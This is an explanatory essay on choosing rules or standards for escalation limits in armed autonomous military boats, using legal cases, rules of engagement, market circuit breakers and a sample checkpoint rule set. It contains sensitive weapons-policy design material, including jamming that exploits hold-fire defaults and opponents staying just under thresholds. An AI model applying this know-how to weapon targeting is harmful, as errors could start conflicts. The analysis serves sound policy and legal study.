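# Rules versus Standards in Escalation Limits for Autonomous Military Systems

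## What rules, standards and escalation limits are

Legal norms come in two forms. A rule fixes in advance the facts that decide a case. A standard states an aim or a quality, such as "reasonable" or "safe", and leaves someone to judge in each case whether the conduct meets it. Judges and legal scholars have argued for decades over which form works better, mostly for governing drivers, polluters and taxpayers. The same choice arises in setting limits on autonomous military systems, which are weapons or vehicles that select their own actions once humans have sent them out. An escalation limit stops such a system from taking an action likely to widen or intensify a conflict unless a human orders it, and it can be written as a rule, a standard or a mixture of the two.

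Bodansky (2003), in *Rules and Standards in International Law*, points out that a speed limit can be a rule that forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour or a standard that requires drivers to travel at a safe speed. Like every rule, the 55-mile limit attaches a fixed result to a set of trigger facts. Once a police officer has established the driver's speed, the case is decided, even if the road was dry and empty. Under the standard, someone has to decide how much the fog, the traffic and the state of the brakes matter. A rule that is easy to apply is not necessarily a good one. In divorce law, another of Bodansky's examples, a rule that the mother always gets custody is far easier to apply than the "best interests of the child" standard, but few people would now defend it for that reason.

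In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. Most of the article is about how this difference affects costs, since rules typically cost more to write and standards more to apply. How much detail a norm contains is a separate matter, and Kaplow (2012) again separates it from timing in *General Characteristics of Rules*. A single national speed limit is a simple rule. A long table of limits by vehicle, road and weather is more complex, but it is still a rule if it exists before the driver sets out.

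Kaplow's definition needs one adjustment for weapons. A jury gives a standard its content after the accident, but an escalation limit is useless unless it works before the shot. Whatever onboard system judges the shot must therefore give the standard its content after the machine proposes to fire and before it fires. Human reviewers may judge the same shot again later, with more time, and may reach a different conclusion.

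### Two railway crossings

Lawyers usually teach the distinction through two American cases about level crossings. In the earlier one, a train travelling at sixty miles an hour or more killed Nathan Goodman as he drove a truck over a crossing he knew, in daylight. His widow argued that a railway building 243 feet up the line had hidden the train until he was about twenty feet from the first rail, and he had already slowed to five or six miles an hour. The jury found for her and the appeal court agreed, but Holmes (1927), writing for the Supreme Court in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, reversed the judgment. He held that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle, although stopping to look will usually be enough. Holmes accepted that courts generally leave questions of due care to a jury, but thought that a clear standard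 of conduct should be "laid down once for all by the Courts". Later writers call this kind of clear standard a rule.

Seven years later, the U.S. Supreme Court returned to the rule in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped before crossing and looked north, but a string of boxcars on the nearest track blocked his view. He listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train doing 25 to 30 miles an hour hit the truck on the main track. The lower courts, following *Goodman*, ruled against him without letting the jury decide, and the Supreme Court reversed them.

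Justice Benjamin Cardozo's opinion considered what would happen if drivers got out to look. Hardly anyone does, he reasoned, and those who do may learn nothing, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds and can arrive while the driver is walking back to the cab. Pokora also had no good place to leave the truck. Boxcars might roll into it on the side track, and if he left it at the kerb, the walk back and forth would make the observation worthless. Cardozo therefore left it to a jury to decide whether "reasonable caution" forbade going forward on hearing alone. The opinion did not overrule *Goodman*. It accepted the result as correct, since Goodman had eighteen feet of clear view and failed to look, but limited the remark about getting out.

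Cardozo warned that courts need to take the most care in framing rules when there is no background of experience to draw on, because such rules are "artificially developed, and imposed from without". Anyone drafting limits for uncrewed boats is close to that position. But the lack of experience also weakens the case for a standard. Cardozo could leave the question to a jury because jurors knew how sensible drivers behave at crossings, and nobody yet has a comparable sense of how an uncrewed boat should behave near a hostile navy.

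### A difference of degree

Neither case is a pure example of a rule or a standard. Holmes's rule applies when a driver "cannot be sure otherwise", and deciding when that is so takes judgment. Cardozo's survey of other courts shows that they had already settled at different points between the two. Pennsylvania and a few other states required drivers to stop however clear the tracks were. Most states required drivers to look and listen, and generally let a jury decide whether the circumstances also called for a stop.

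Bodansky therefore treats rules and standards as points on a continuum, along which a norm can move in either direction. A rule becomes less certain as it gathers exceptions that take judgment to apply, as happened to the *Goodman* rule after seven years. A standard becomes more like a rule as decided cases narrow the room for discretion. If a navy's reviewers ruled on several hundred incidents under the phrase "serious escalation" and circulated their rulings, the next officer to apply the phrase would have something close to a rulebook. The law on war contains both forms. Article 51 of the UN Charter permits self-defence in response to an armed attack, which is a comparatively objective trigger. The older standard that the American statesman Daniel Webster stated in the *Caroline* case depended on whether the need for self-defence was instant and overwhelming.

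Rules typically go wrong by being over-inclusive or under-inclusive. An over-inclusive rule blocks actions that its purpose gives no reason to block, as when a 55-mph speed limit slows an ambulance. An under-inclusive rule permits actions that its purpose gives reason to block, as when a ban on driving cars in a park lets in motorcycles, which are just as objectionable. Finding either fault requires knowing the rule's purpose as well as its text, and the same rule can have both.

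### Escalation, and why the limit cannot wait

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the research organisation RAND for the U.S. Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. More shooting is therefore not always escalation, but even a single shot can be if one side believes it crosses such a threshold. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target only because they suited the task. Nobody had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the strike as a major escalation.

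In what the RAND study calls inadvertent escalation, one side acts on purpose without seeing that the other will read the act as escalatory. In accidental escalation, someone makes a mistake, such as bombing the wrong target or straying over a border, or leaders fail to set suitable orders. In deliberate escalation, one side chooses to escalate to gain an advantage or send a signal. An escalation limit leaves deliberate escalation to humans, who can always give the order, and is meant to keep a machine from starting either of the other kinds. Rules suit accidents at a border because borders have coordinates. Inadvertent escalation is harder to capture in a rule because it depends on how an adversary will interpret the act, which the adversary may not decide until the act occurs.

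Checks on individual shots also cannot catch escalation that builds up gradually. The American submarine campaign against Japanese shipping in the Second World War grew from near insignificance until it destroyed Japan's economy, although no single action changed the terms of the war.

*Dangerous Thresholds* observes that technology that lets a force fight faster and at longer range also lets it cross thresholds faster. Two boats approaching each other at thirty knots apiece close a nautical mile in one minute. In that minute, an officer ashore would have to receive the boat's proposal, understand the situation and answer, over a radio link that the other side may be jamming. So the boat itself has to apply the limit, immediately sorting proposals into those it may carry out and those that need a human order. Humans still decide the cases that the limit holds back, and the boat holds its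 fire until they do. If the sorting also waited for a human, every proposal would go to a human and the boat would be a remotely controlled weapon, which is a reasonable choice for some missions.

### What armed forces already have

Armed forces have long set limits like these for their own people through rules of engagement, which are orders on when and how they may use force. The official American definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) reproduces, describes them as directives from competent military authority that set out the circumstances and limitations under which forces will start or continue combat. According to legend, an officer at Bunker Hill in 1775 ordered the American rebels not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. *Rules of Engagement*, a textbook chapter, says this order could be an early example, but that it is clearer and shorter than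 rules of engagement usually are.

Rules of engagement contain standards as well as rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists prohibitions, restrictions and permissions that any country can adapt. Many entries carry the word "SPECIFY", where the drafter must insert a range, a weapon type, a nationality or a kind of conduct, which makes the entry more like a rule. The handbook's provisions on self-defence are closer to standards, because they depend on whether someone has shown "hostile intent" and whether the force used in response is necessary and proportional. If the orders do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority to use it except in self-defence.

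The handbook also includes a close human precedent for an escalation limit. A drafter can mark a measure as "retained" by a named level of command. Forces may then use it only after the commander at that level has positively approved it, either case by case or for a stated period, area or mission.

American policy on autonomous systems is much less specific. According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, an account of the US Navy's 2022 legal manual, an uncrewed vessel can be a warship, and Defense Department policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. "Appropriate" is a standard that requires a drafter to draw a line but doesn't specify where.

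### A patrol of uncrewed boats

Suppose that a navy patrols a disputed sea boundary with armed uncrewed boats. All figures in this example are illustrative. The boats' software makes 1,000 proposals to fire each year. A panel of officers, given time and all the relevant information, would call 100 of them escalatory and the other 900 harmless. A duty officer could easily read them all, since they average fewer than three a day, but may have only seconds to answer each one.

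The navy could write its escalation limit as a rule: *no firing across the boundary line without a human order*. If both trigger facts hold (the shot would cross the line and no human has ordered it), the boat does not fire. Or the navy could write a standard: *no firing that a reasonable commander would regard as a serious escalation*. Since no commander is on the boat, a model judge (a trained model that decides whether a proposed action meets a standard) has to apply it.

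Either version can fail through a missed escalation, where the limit allows an escalatory action, or a false block, where it stops a harmless one. The rule is under-inclusive because it allows a boat to sink a crewed coastguard cutter on the boat's own side of the line. It is also over-inclusive because it stops the boat from shooting at a drifting mine fifty metres beyond the line. A good model judge would get both cases right, but a poor one could get either wrong. The panel's verdicts determine which actions count as escalatory, but they are imperfect. Like the panel's members, NATO's planners in 1995 were competent officers, and they did not foresee how the Serbs would interpret the use of a cruise missile.

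A rule can be precise and still be hard to obey or check. In a disputed sea, each side draws its own boundary line, so a precise order has to give coordinates rather than refer to "the boundary line". Whether the boat can then observe the facts the rule depends on is a matter of its sensors. A ban on firing at any vessel with more than ten people aboard is precise, but radar cannot count the people aboard. Even the position of a shot relative to the line becomes doubtful if someone jams the satellite signal.

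Auditability is the degree to which a reviewer can establish from the records whether the boat kept the limit. In *Pokora* the railway argued that the driver could have glimpsed the main track in time, but it had never proved the dimensions of the truck, so the court could not tell how far back he sat. Similarly, if a boat computes its position correctly but keeps no log, reviewers cannot check whether it kept even a precise rule. A vague standard can be easier to review than a precise rule without a log, provided the boat stores its sensor data and the model judge's decision, because a second panel can then examine the same data and say whether it agrees. The human order also needs a record. Under the Sanremo procedure, a commander's approval for a retained measure is sent by the quickest appropriate means, and formal confirmation follows.

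## Choosing between a rule and a standard

The navy in the example has two drafts of its escalation limit, the boundary-line rule and the serious-escalation standard. Legal scholars broadly agree on what to consider when choosing between drafts like these. Bodansky collects these considerations from the literature on domestic law, drawing partly on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Problems with Rules* (1995), then examines how far they apply between states. Most of these considerations rest on the assumption that a human will apply the standard and will have time to think. When a model applies it in a fraction of a second, some of the usual reasons for a standard weaken, and at least one becomes a reason for a rule.

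### How often the case recurs

Rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so Kaplow favours rules where similar cases come up often. Parts of traffic law and income tax law, for example, apply to millions of people and billions of transactions. Where cases are rare and varied, settling each one as it arises can cost less.

Suppose that a rule takes 500 units of resources to write and 1 per decision to apply, while a standard takes 50 to write and 10 per decision when officers apply it. (These figures, like all the others for the patrol, are illustrative.) After *n* decisions, the rule has taken 500 + *n* units and the standard 50 + 10*n*. The totals are equal when 9*n* = 450, or *n* = 50. If the limit will only ever cover twenty shots, the standard takes fewer resources, at 250 units against 520. The patrol makes 1,000 proposals a year, so it passes 50 decisions in under three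 weeks.

Now suppose a model judge applies the standard at a cost of 1 per decision, the same as the rule. The navy must first check that the model judge's decisions are good enough, which costs *V*. The standard then costs 50 + *V* + *n* and the rule costs 500 + *n*, so the rule is cheaper whenever *V* is more than 450, regardless of the number of decisions.

| Decisions | Rule | Standard, applied by officers | Standard, applied by a model |
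|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 510 | 150 | 60 + *V* |
| 50 | 550 | 550 | 100 + *V* |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 10,050 | 1,050 + *V* |

The expense of using a standard now comes from validating the model that applies it, rather than from applying it in each case. A navy with a thousand boats therefore has no more reason than a navy with ten to choose a rule to save on running costs, although in Kaplow's account frequent application was the main reason to prefer a rule.

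The navy will probably have to pay for validation more than once. If the first round costs 300 and each retraining of the model adds another 100, the standard is cheaper at first, but the second retraining raises *V* to 500, which makes the rule cheaper. But if the navy also has to revise the rule just as often, at 100 each time, the standard remains cheaper. So the drafter needs to estimate which of the two will go out of date faster, and that depends on the opponent as much as on the navy.

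The option in the officers' column is also less practical at sea than it looks. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) points out that, other things being equal, the faster system wins the engagement, so a boat that waits for an officer is at a disadvantage. Officers may not add much even when there are minutes to spare. *Preventing a flash war*, an essay by two academics and a serving US Army officer published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a hypothetical commander whose system warns of tanks crossing a border and proposes several responses. With no time to verify the warning, the commander would probably defer to the machine. An officer who approves whatever the model recommends adds almost nothing to its decisions but costs 10 per decision, compared with 1 for the model.

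### Varied facts and costly errors

A rule works badly when the relevant facts vary too much to list. Bodansky gives the example of a ban on bombing chemical factories. The pollution would often outweigh the military gain, but some factories matter a great deal to the enemy's war effort and some would pollute very little. Military officials therefore argue for general principles such as proportionality, which let a commander weigh everything about the target. The law on methods of warfare consists largely of such standards, while the law on prisoners of war and medical personnel has much more precise rules, perhaps because their situation varies less from one war to the next.

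The patrol meets both kinds of case. One drifting mine is much like another, but a foreign vessel that comes close may be fishing, lost, testing the boat's reactions or about to attack. The drafter can reduce this variety, which a legislature rarely can. Anderson and colleagues describe how armed forces already do this with highly automated missile defences such as the American Patriot and Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Forces generally use these systems only in defence, against other machines, in places where civilians run little risk, and with human operators who can override them. A navy could likewise arm its boats only against mines, or keep them to waters closed to civilian traffic. A short rule might then cover nearly every case.

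Standards also adapt more easily than rules. When someone invents better safety equipment, courts can interpret a duty of "reasonable care" to cover it, whereas a rule naming the old equipment must be amended. A model judge offers only part of this advantage. A commander who meets an unfamiliar type of vessel can reconsider what would count as a serious escalation. The model will also produce an answer, but nobody has checked its answers for such vessels, and doing so requires more validation.

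The two kinds of error in an escalation limit are not equally harmful. A false block sends the decision to a human, who can still order the shot, but after a missed escalation nobody can take the shot back. Bodansky reports that high stakes strengthen the case for standards, because a rule that gives the wrong answer in wartime does great harm, but this reasoning treats the two errors as roughly equal. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* presents an economic model of a regulator and the firms it regulates. In the model, firms under a standard must guess how much care the regulator will eventually demand, and standards are relatively more attractive when firms that guess wrong can adjust cheaply. A factory can adjust by replacing a filter that is too weak, but no adjustment is possible after an autonomous boat has sunk a coastguard cutter.

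High stakes can therefore favour a deliberately over-inclusive rule. The main exception is when wrongly blocking an action would do serious harm within seconds, before a human order could correct the mistake, for instance when the boat is screening a crewed ship from a missile.

The cost comparison should also include errors. Suppose *V* is 2,450, which makes the rule cheaper by 2,000, and a missed escalation is priced at 1,000. The model judge is then worth its extra cost if it prevents at least three more missed escalations than the rule does and makes no more false blocks. At a price of 100,000, preventing one more would justify spending far more on validation. Nobody knows the real price, since the result could be anything from an angry diplomatic note to a war. Drafters who use a single number should check whether they would make the same choice if it were ten times larger.

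Twenty boats with the same model judge would all misjudge the same situation, whereas twenty human captains would misjudge different ones. A rule's mistakes are also repeated across the fleet, but a careful reader can find many of them before the boats sail. If a mistake does happen at sea, the opponent's machines may react to it within seconds. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay is mostly about this danger, a "flash war" in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than any commander can intervene.

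### Trust and information

Lawmakers tend to write rules when they distrust the people who will apply them, and standards when they trust those people. Sunstein and Bodansky both treat this as a problem of control, because a judge or official may use discretion to pursue private preferences, and a rule leaves less room to do so. An AI model acting as judge has no career to advance and no grudge against the other side, but the drafter may still distrust it because its training examples may have been poor, the case may be unlike any of them, or an opponent may have learned which actions it permits.

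The choice between a rule and a standard also affects who makes policy. One argument for rules in a democracy is that elected representatives, rather than judges, should decide what the law requires. If a navy orders its boats to avoid "serious escalation" and a contractor trains the model, the contractor in practice decides what "serious" means by choosing the training examples. Admirals and ministers may never see that choice. The navy can reduce the problem by having its own officers judge the training cases, but those officers then do much of the work needed to write a rule.

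Bodansky also records an argument for standards that depends on a human applying them. Judges applying a standard have to give reasons and take responsibility for the result, because they can't say that a rule left them no choice. A model acting as judge can produce reasons, but it cannot take responsibility for them. If the navy wants someone to take responsibility, it has to be the officers who approved the model or the panel that reviews its decisions.

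The last consideration is how much the drafter knows beforehand. Writing a rule takes more knowledge than writing a standard, because the drafter has to decide now what should happen later. In the UN climate convention, governments set the aim of avoiding "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not specify a concentration of greenhouse gases, such as 450 or 550 parts per million. Bodansky attributes this partly to politics and partly to scientists' inability at the time to say how much harm each level would do.

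On this view, navies with little experience of armed uncrewed boats should choose a standard. But a model judge needs much of the knowledge they lack, in the form of cases that competent officers have already judged. Without those cases, a navy could adopt a standard and have no model that can apply it reliably.

A navy could start by sending every doubtful shot to a human and recording the decisions. After two years, it could write rules for the situations that officers always decided the same way, and use the decisions in the other situations to train a model. During those two years, its boats would hold fire whenever the radio link failed. Some navies would accept this where tensions are low, but few would in a war.

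### Would prediction technology end the choice?

Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, argue that the trade-off will disappear. Lawmakers would state a goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering all possible scenarios. When someone faced a legal choice, the machine would send them the right command, which Casey and Niblett call a micro-directive. A micro-directive is as clear as a rule, because it tells the person exactly what to do, and it fits the circumstances as closely as a standard would. The law could then adapt to new situations without further action by legislators or judges.

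For the patrol, a micro-directive might be "do not fire on this contact unless it comes within 400 metres", and it might change a minute later if the contact turns away. An uncrewed boat suits micro-directives better than a human driver does because it can receive thousands of commands an hour and follow them exactly, though the commands may still be wrong.

The machine needs a goal before it can translate anything. "Prevent serious escalation" is not enough, because a boat that never fires achieves it. Someone has to decide how many false blocks to accept to prevent one missed escalation, and how much risk to the navy's own sailors to accept to avoid provoking a neighbour. The word "serious" in the original standard leaves both questions open. With micro-directives, somebody would have to answer them with numbers, and the danger is that engineers would do it without anyone noticing that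 it was a political decision.

The catalogue also can't cover every scenario in a conflict. Prediction works best where the future resembles the past, as it mostly does on a motorway. Unlike drivers, an enemy navy has every reason to look for manoeuvres that the machine handles badly. The most dangerous situations are likely to be ones for which the machine has no good precedent, and its commands would still look as precise as the rest.

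Inspection is harder too. Each command a boat received would be a clear rule, so a reviewer could easily confirm that the boat obeyed it. To confirm that the command was right, the reviewer would have to examine the model that produced it, because nobody could read a catalogue with an entry for every scenario.

The distinction between rules and standards still holds under Kaplow's definition. A catalogue that the machine compiles before the boats sail is a very long rule. If the machine instead works out each command on the spot, a model judge is applying a standard and issuing the result as an order. The navy has to validate the machine in either case, so the cost that Casey and Niblett expect to vanish returns as *V*.

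Better computation could even lead lawmakers to choose standards over rules. Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* argues that the chief drawback of standards is uncertainty about how someone will apply them, and that this uncertainty shrinks as software gets better at predicting the outcome. The navy could run the model judge on thousands of imagined encounters before the patrol, so that commanders know roughly what it will allow. They would then have some of the predictability of a rule without having written one, but only for the encounters that somebody had imagined.

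### A legal duty to exercise discretion

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue against letting the navy choose whichever draft works better if the boats may attack people. In their view, the law obliges commanders to exercise discretion during an attack, and a weapon that decides by instructions fixed beforehand is unlawful however well it performs. Lieblich (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, set out the steps of this argument for a UN meeting of experts in Geneva.

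Lieblich's argument starts from a change in war. Older law, such as the United States' Lieber Code of 1863, treated enemy citizens as part of the enemy and subject to the hardships of war. Most wars today are between a state and armed groups, often in places where no accountable government protects the population. The attacking state decides what happens to the people there, much as a government agency makes decisions about the people under its power, so Lieblich applies the principles that govern agencies. Administrative law requires officials to consider each case in light of its circumstances, the purpose of their powers and the interests of those affected. It also forbids them to bind themselves by deciding cases in advance.

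Lieblich finds a similar duty in the law of war. Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires "constant care" in military operations, which Lieblich reads as a duty to exercise discretion right up to pulling the trigger. An autonomous weapon that cannot reflect on its own reasoning as humans can cannot exercise that discretion, because its makers settled its decisions when they wrote its algorithms. This matters, Lieblich argues, because people whose lives are at stake are owed consideration as individuals, and because decisions fixed in advance tend to turn out badly over time in something as complex as war.

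Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that humans do exercise discretion, only earlier. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, whose 2013 article Lieblich cites, attribute it to the programmers who design the system and the commander who decides to deploy it. Lieblich answers that the programmers' discretion still comes too early, which was the original objection. Lieblich also argues that the commander has not really decided what the weapon will do if its behaviour is hard to predict, while a weapon whose behaviour is easy to predict is too crude to meet the law's complex standards. If a human can adjust the weapon until the last minute, it may not be autonomous.

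The answer about programmers is convincing, but the answer about commanders proves less than it seems to. Armies limit the discretion of human soldiers too. An order is meant to settle a matter so that the soldier need not weigh it again, and soldiers have to refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. Many accepted weapons also complete an attack without a final human decision. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction (2025)*, a defence of autonomous weapons, notes that a broad definition of them includes missiles that home on radar signals and guns that defend ships automatically. Lieblich could reply that a commander knows what a radar-homing missile will attack. But then the weapon's lawfulness depends on whether the commander can foresee its behaviour, and a commander can foresee the effect of a short rule far better than the decisions of a model judge.

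Another reply is that a weapon can freeze when a situation is too complex for it and leave the decision to humans. An escalation limit works this way, but Lieblich responds that recognising a situation as too complex already takes discretion. This is a serious problem for the navy's standard, under which the model must recognise a serious escalation before it can hold back. It is less of a problem for the rule, because a human had time to decide where to put the line and the model does not need discretion to establish whether a shot would cross it. But the rule does not supply discretion for the shots it allows.

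Lieblich doubts the common defense that autonomous weapons are lawful where no civilians are present, such as on the open sea. Soldiers are legitimate targets partly because they pose a threat, and nobody may attack those who are wounded or have surrendered, so someone has to judge whether a particular sailor is still fighting. Drifting mines and empty boats require no such judgment. A navy that takes the duty seriously could let its boats fire on such objects under a rule and require a human order for any target with people aboard, provided it can tell which is which.

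Anderson and colleagues reject the idea that autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful and would adapt existing law to them. They imagine a weapon that fires independently but refers the decision to a higher authority when estimated civilian damage exceeds a set level, though they note that no system in 2014 could make such an estimate. They also argue that speed can protect civilians, because people have less time to move into the line of fire after a target is identified. Schmitt, answering a call by Human Rights Watch for a ban, adds that weapons that cannot meet the law's standards are already illegal without a new treaty. These are good reasons against a general ban, but they don't show that a commander may stop paying attention once the boats have sailed.

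*Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a more recent argument for discretion, based on the fact that the law of war permits force against legitimate targets but never requires it. Human fighters can decline to take a lawful shot, and the article treats this capacity as central to how the law restrains war. The argument doesn't depend on machines being bad at applying the law. An escalation limit has the same gap between permitting force and requiring it. It lists or describes the shots that need a human order, and an autonomous boat that finds no reason to hold back will fire, even where a human captain might have chosen not to.

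The Geneva Academy, a centre for humanitarian law, takes a position between a ban and full delegation. It would have humans set boundaries in space and time for every attack, so that they can notice when circumstances change and adjust. For the patrol, this could mean an authorisation to fire that covers ten square miles and expires after six hours. The boundaries would be rules, but an officer would use judgment to decide whether to renew them, and would have hours to do so.

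### What US stock exchanges did after 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges faced a choice similar to the navy's after machines had already caused damage. Exchanges can cancel, or "break", a trade whose price is "clearly erroneous", for instance because a computer malfunctioned. According to Hedgeweek's *SEC approves new exchange rules breaking erroneous trades*, their practices once varied, and automated trading made these differences riskier because one firm's mistaken trades could set off similar ones across several markets. By 2010, exchanges could break a trade only if its price was at least 10, 5 or 3 per cent away from a reference price, usually the last sale price, with smaller percentages for more expensive shares. But they could also choose a higher threshold when they saw fit.

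On 6 May 2010 the prices of many shares collapsed and recovered within minutes. The exchanges decided afterwards to cancel only trades made at least 60 per cent away from the earlier prices. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010) reported that they cancelled nearly 21,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, said that the process was unclear to investors and had added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, said that the announcement of which trades would be cancelled was delayed because the exchanges took time to agree on the percentage.

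The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) removed most of that choice four months later. The exchanges would break every trade at least 30 per cent away from the reference price if an event affected twenty or more securities, and every trade at least 10 per cent away if it affected five to nineteen. Shares subject to a new automatic trading pause kept the thresholds of 10, 5 and 3 per cent, now measured from the price that triggered the pause. The exchanges could also no longer cite "extraordinary market conditions or other circumstances" to cancel trades outside the guidelines.

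In the largest events, the exchanges still had discretion to choose the reference price and the period under review. The investment firm BlackRock complained that this could defeat the purpose, since a 30 per cent threshold means little until the reference price is known. The trading firm Knight Capital had the opposite objection. It preferred an approach based on principles, particularly for rarely traded shares and for news that forces investors to revalue a company.

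Over the next twelve years the exchanges moved from cancelling bad trades to preventing them with price bands, outside which a trade cannot normally take place. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) made that exchange's 2010 changes permanent and largely ended later review of trades inside the bands during regular hours. Trades could still be reviewed in cases such as a system fault or a reference price that an exchange officer found to be wrong. But the bands halted trading 1,529 times on 24 August 2015, according to a BATS executive cited in Markets Media's *Exchanges Plan Erroneous Revamp*, and the exchanges then set out to reduce the number of pauses.

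A navy can copy only the later part of this history. The exchanges could try a threshold, cancel trades when it failed and revise it with years of data, but a navy's limit has to work before a shot is fired. The exchanges could also halt trading for everyone at once. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law essay proposes a military equivalent, a treaty under which automated systems on all sides would pause when a measure of escalation rose too fast. The measure might count combatants, fronts and types of weapon. But the essay acknowledges that no central authority controls a battlefield, and that an aggressor might gain by staying below the threshold for a pause.

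The Investment Company Institute, which represents funds, raised the same worry about the 2010 thresholds. It warned the SEC that a trader might deliberately cause an erroneous trade in one more security to push an event into a category with a looser threshold. When nineteen securities were affected, for example, an erroneous trade in a twentieth would bring in the looser 30 per cent threshold. The SEC replied that it would pursue illegal manipulation vigorously and watch for distortions during the trial period. But a navy that publishes a numerical limit has no such regulator to punish an opponent for staying just inside it.

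## Writing a limit as a rule a machine can check

Suppose the navy has chosen the rule. Its draft, *no firing across the boundary line without a human order*, would be clear enough for most sailors, but a programmer coding it into a boat would have several questions. Which side's line counts? Does "across" depend on where the target is or on where the shell lands? How old can an order be? What should the boat do when it doesn't know its own position? If the navy leaves these questions open, the programmer will answer them, and the admirals may never find out what the answers were.

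### From a sentence to a working rule

The drafter begins by choosing trigger facts that the boat can establish before it fires. The navy mostly cares about how the other side will react, which no boat can observe in advance. A boat can, however, calculate where its shell will land. The rule therefore uses the landing point as a proxy for that reaction, and the proxy will sometimes be wrong.

Each fact then needs a named source, because a rule is only as checkable as the facts in it. To predict whether a shot would land north of the line (the foreign side in this example), the system uses satellite navigation, the gun's aim and a table of how far its shells fly. Engineers can measure the error in each, and a reviewer can repeat the calculation from the log.

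A rule against firing *when a civilian is present* is less firm than it looks, because no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian. The boat would have to depend on a classifier, a trained model that sorts camera images into categories. If the classifier overlooks the civilians on 5 of every 100 vessels that carry them (an illustrative figure), software that enforces the rule perfectly would still let the boat fire on those five. The log would show that the classifier found no civilian and that the boat acted on that result, but not who was aboard.

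The drafter must also decide what happens when a fact is unknown. Many programs store a fact as either true or false, so a missing reading can be recorded as one or the other without anyone having chosen which. In an escalation limit, "unknown" should normally mean that the boat holds fire, since a human can still order the shot. However, an opponent who learns of this default can keep the boats from firing on their own by jamming their navigation signal. Adding inertial navigation as a second source helps, because it works out a boat's position from its own movements, without a radio signal. Its error grows with time, so the rule must state how much error is acceptable.

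Rules can also conflict. Suppose the boats have orders to shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship they are escorting, but can intercept one only by firing across the line, which another rule forbids. Unless the drafter ranks the two rules, the outcome will depend on whichever check the programmer put first.

An expiry date makes someone review the rule after charts, weapons or enemy tactics have changed. The drafter should attach the date to the permission to fire without an order, not to the ban, because the boats could fire anywhere if the ban expired.

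With illustrative figures, the navy's ten words might become:

> *Hold fire and request an order if a shot could land north of the line through the listed coordinates, or if the boat does not know its position to within 50 metres. In those cases, fire only if the patrol commander has ordered a shot at this target within the past ten minutes. Only the rule on defending crewed ships against missiles outranks this one. All permission to fire without an order ends on 30 June unless the fleet commander renews it.*

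### Ten rules for a checkpoint

Armed forces keep most of their rules of engagement secret, so an invented set is useful for practice. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives ten rules for a simulated four-gate military checkpoint guarded jointly by drones, ground vehicles and robots. The table shortens each rule and separates what an ordinary program could check from what takes judgment.

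| Rule | A program can check | Judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No violent force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent | Whether the action uses force | What confirms hostile intent |
| 2. Identify unknown people and vehicles before escalating | Whether the file holds an identification | Which actions escalate |
| 3. Try de-escalation before containment or force | Whether a warning came first | Whether the attempt was adequate |
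| 4. Keep a standoff distance until identity and intent are verified | The distance, once someone sets a number | When intent is verified |
| 5. Operators cannot override safety or these rules | Which instruction ranks higher | What counts as safety |
| 6. No pursuit beyond the perimeter without authorization | Position and authorization | Very little |
| 7. Stay out of restricted zones unless a verified threat is present | Position | Whether the threat is verified |
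| 8. Only observe and report if noncombatants may be present | Which actions the machine takes | How much suspicion is enough |
| 9. Current sensor data must justify harmful actions | The age of the data | Whether the data justify the action |
| 10. If intent is ambiguous, monitor defensively | Whether the machine is only monitoring | When intent is ambiguous |

Only the pursuit rule is close to complete. A programmer would still have to define "pursuit", but could avoid this by forbidding machines to leave the perimeter for any reason without authorization.

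The rule on hostile intent is less firm than its mention of sensor evidence suggests, because sensors record speed, heading and heat, and someone still has to infer intent from them. A drafter could replace "hostile intent" with facts that a program can check, for example that a vehicle has passed the barrier at more than 30 kilometres an hour after two warnings. But the program would also treat a driver whose brakes had failed as hostile.

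Treaties contain the same kind of hidden standard. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, points out that the ban on attacking civilian objects looks like a rule but depends on a standard, because an object's status turns on whether it makes an effective contribution to military action and whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Townley also describes a standard that can be applied much like a rule. Commanders must do everything "feasible" to verify a target, and in practice they can meet this requirement through a series of concrete steps. The checkpoint's drafters could likewise keep "hostile intent" and list the checks that must come before any finding of it.

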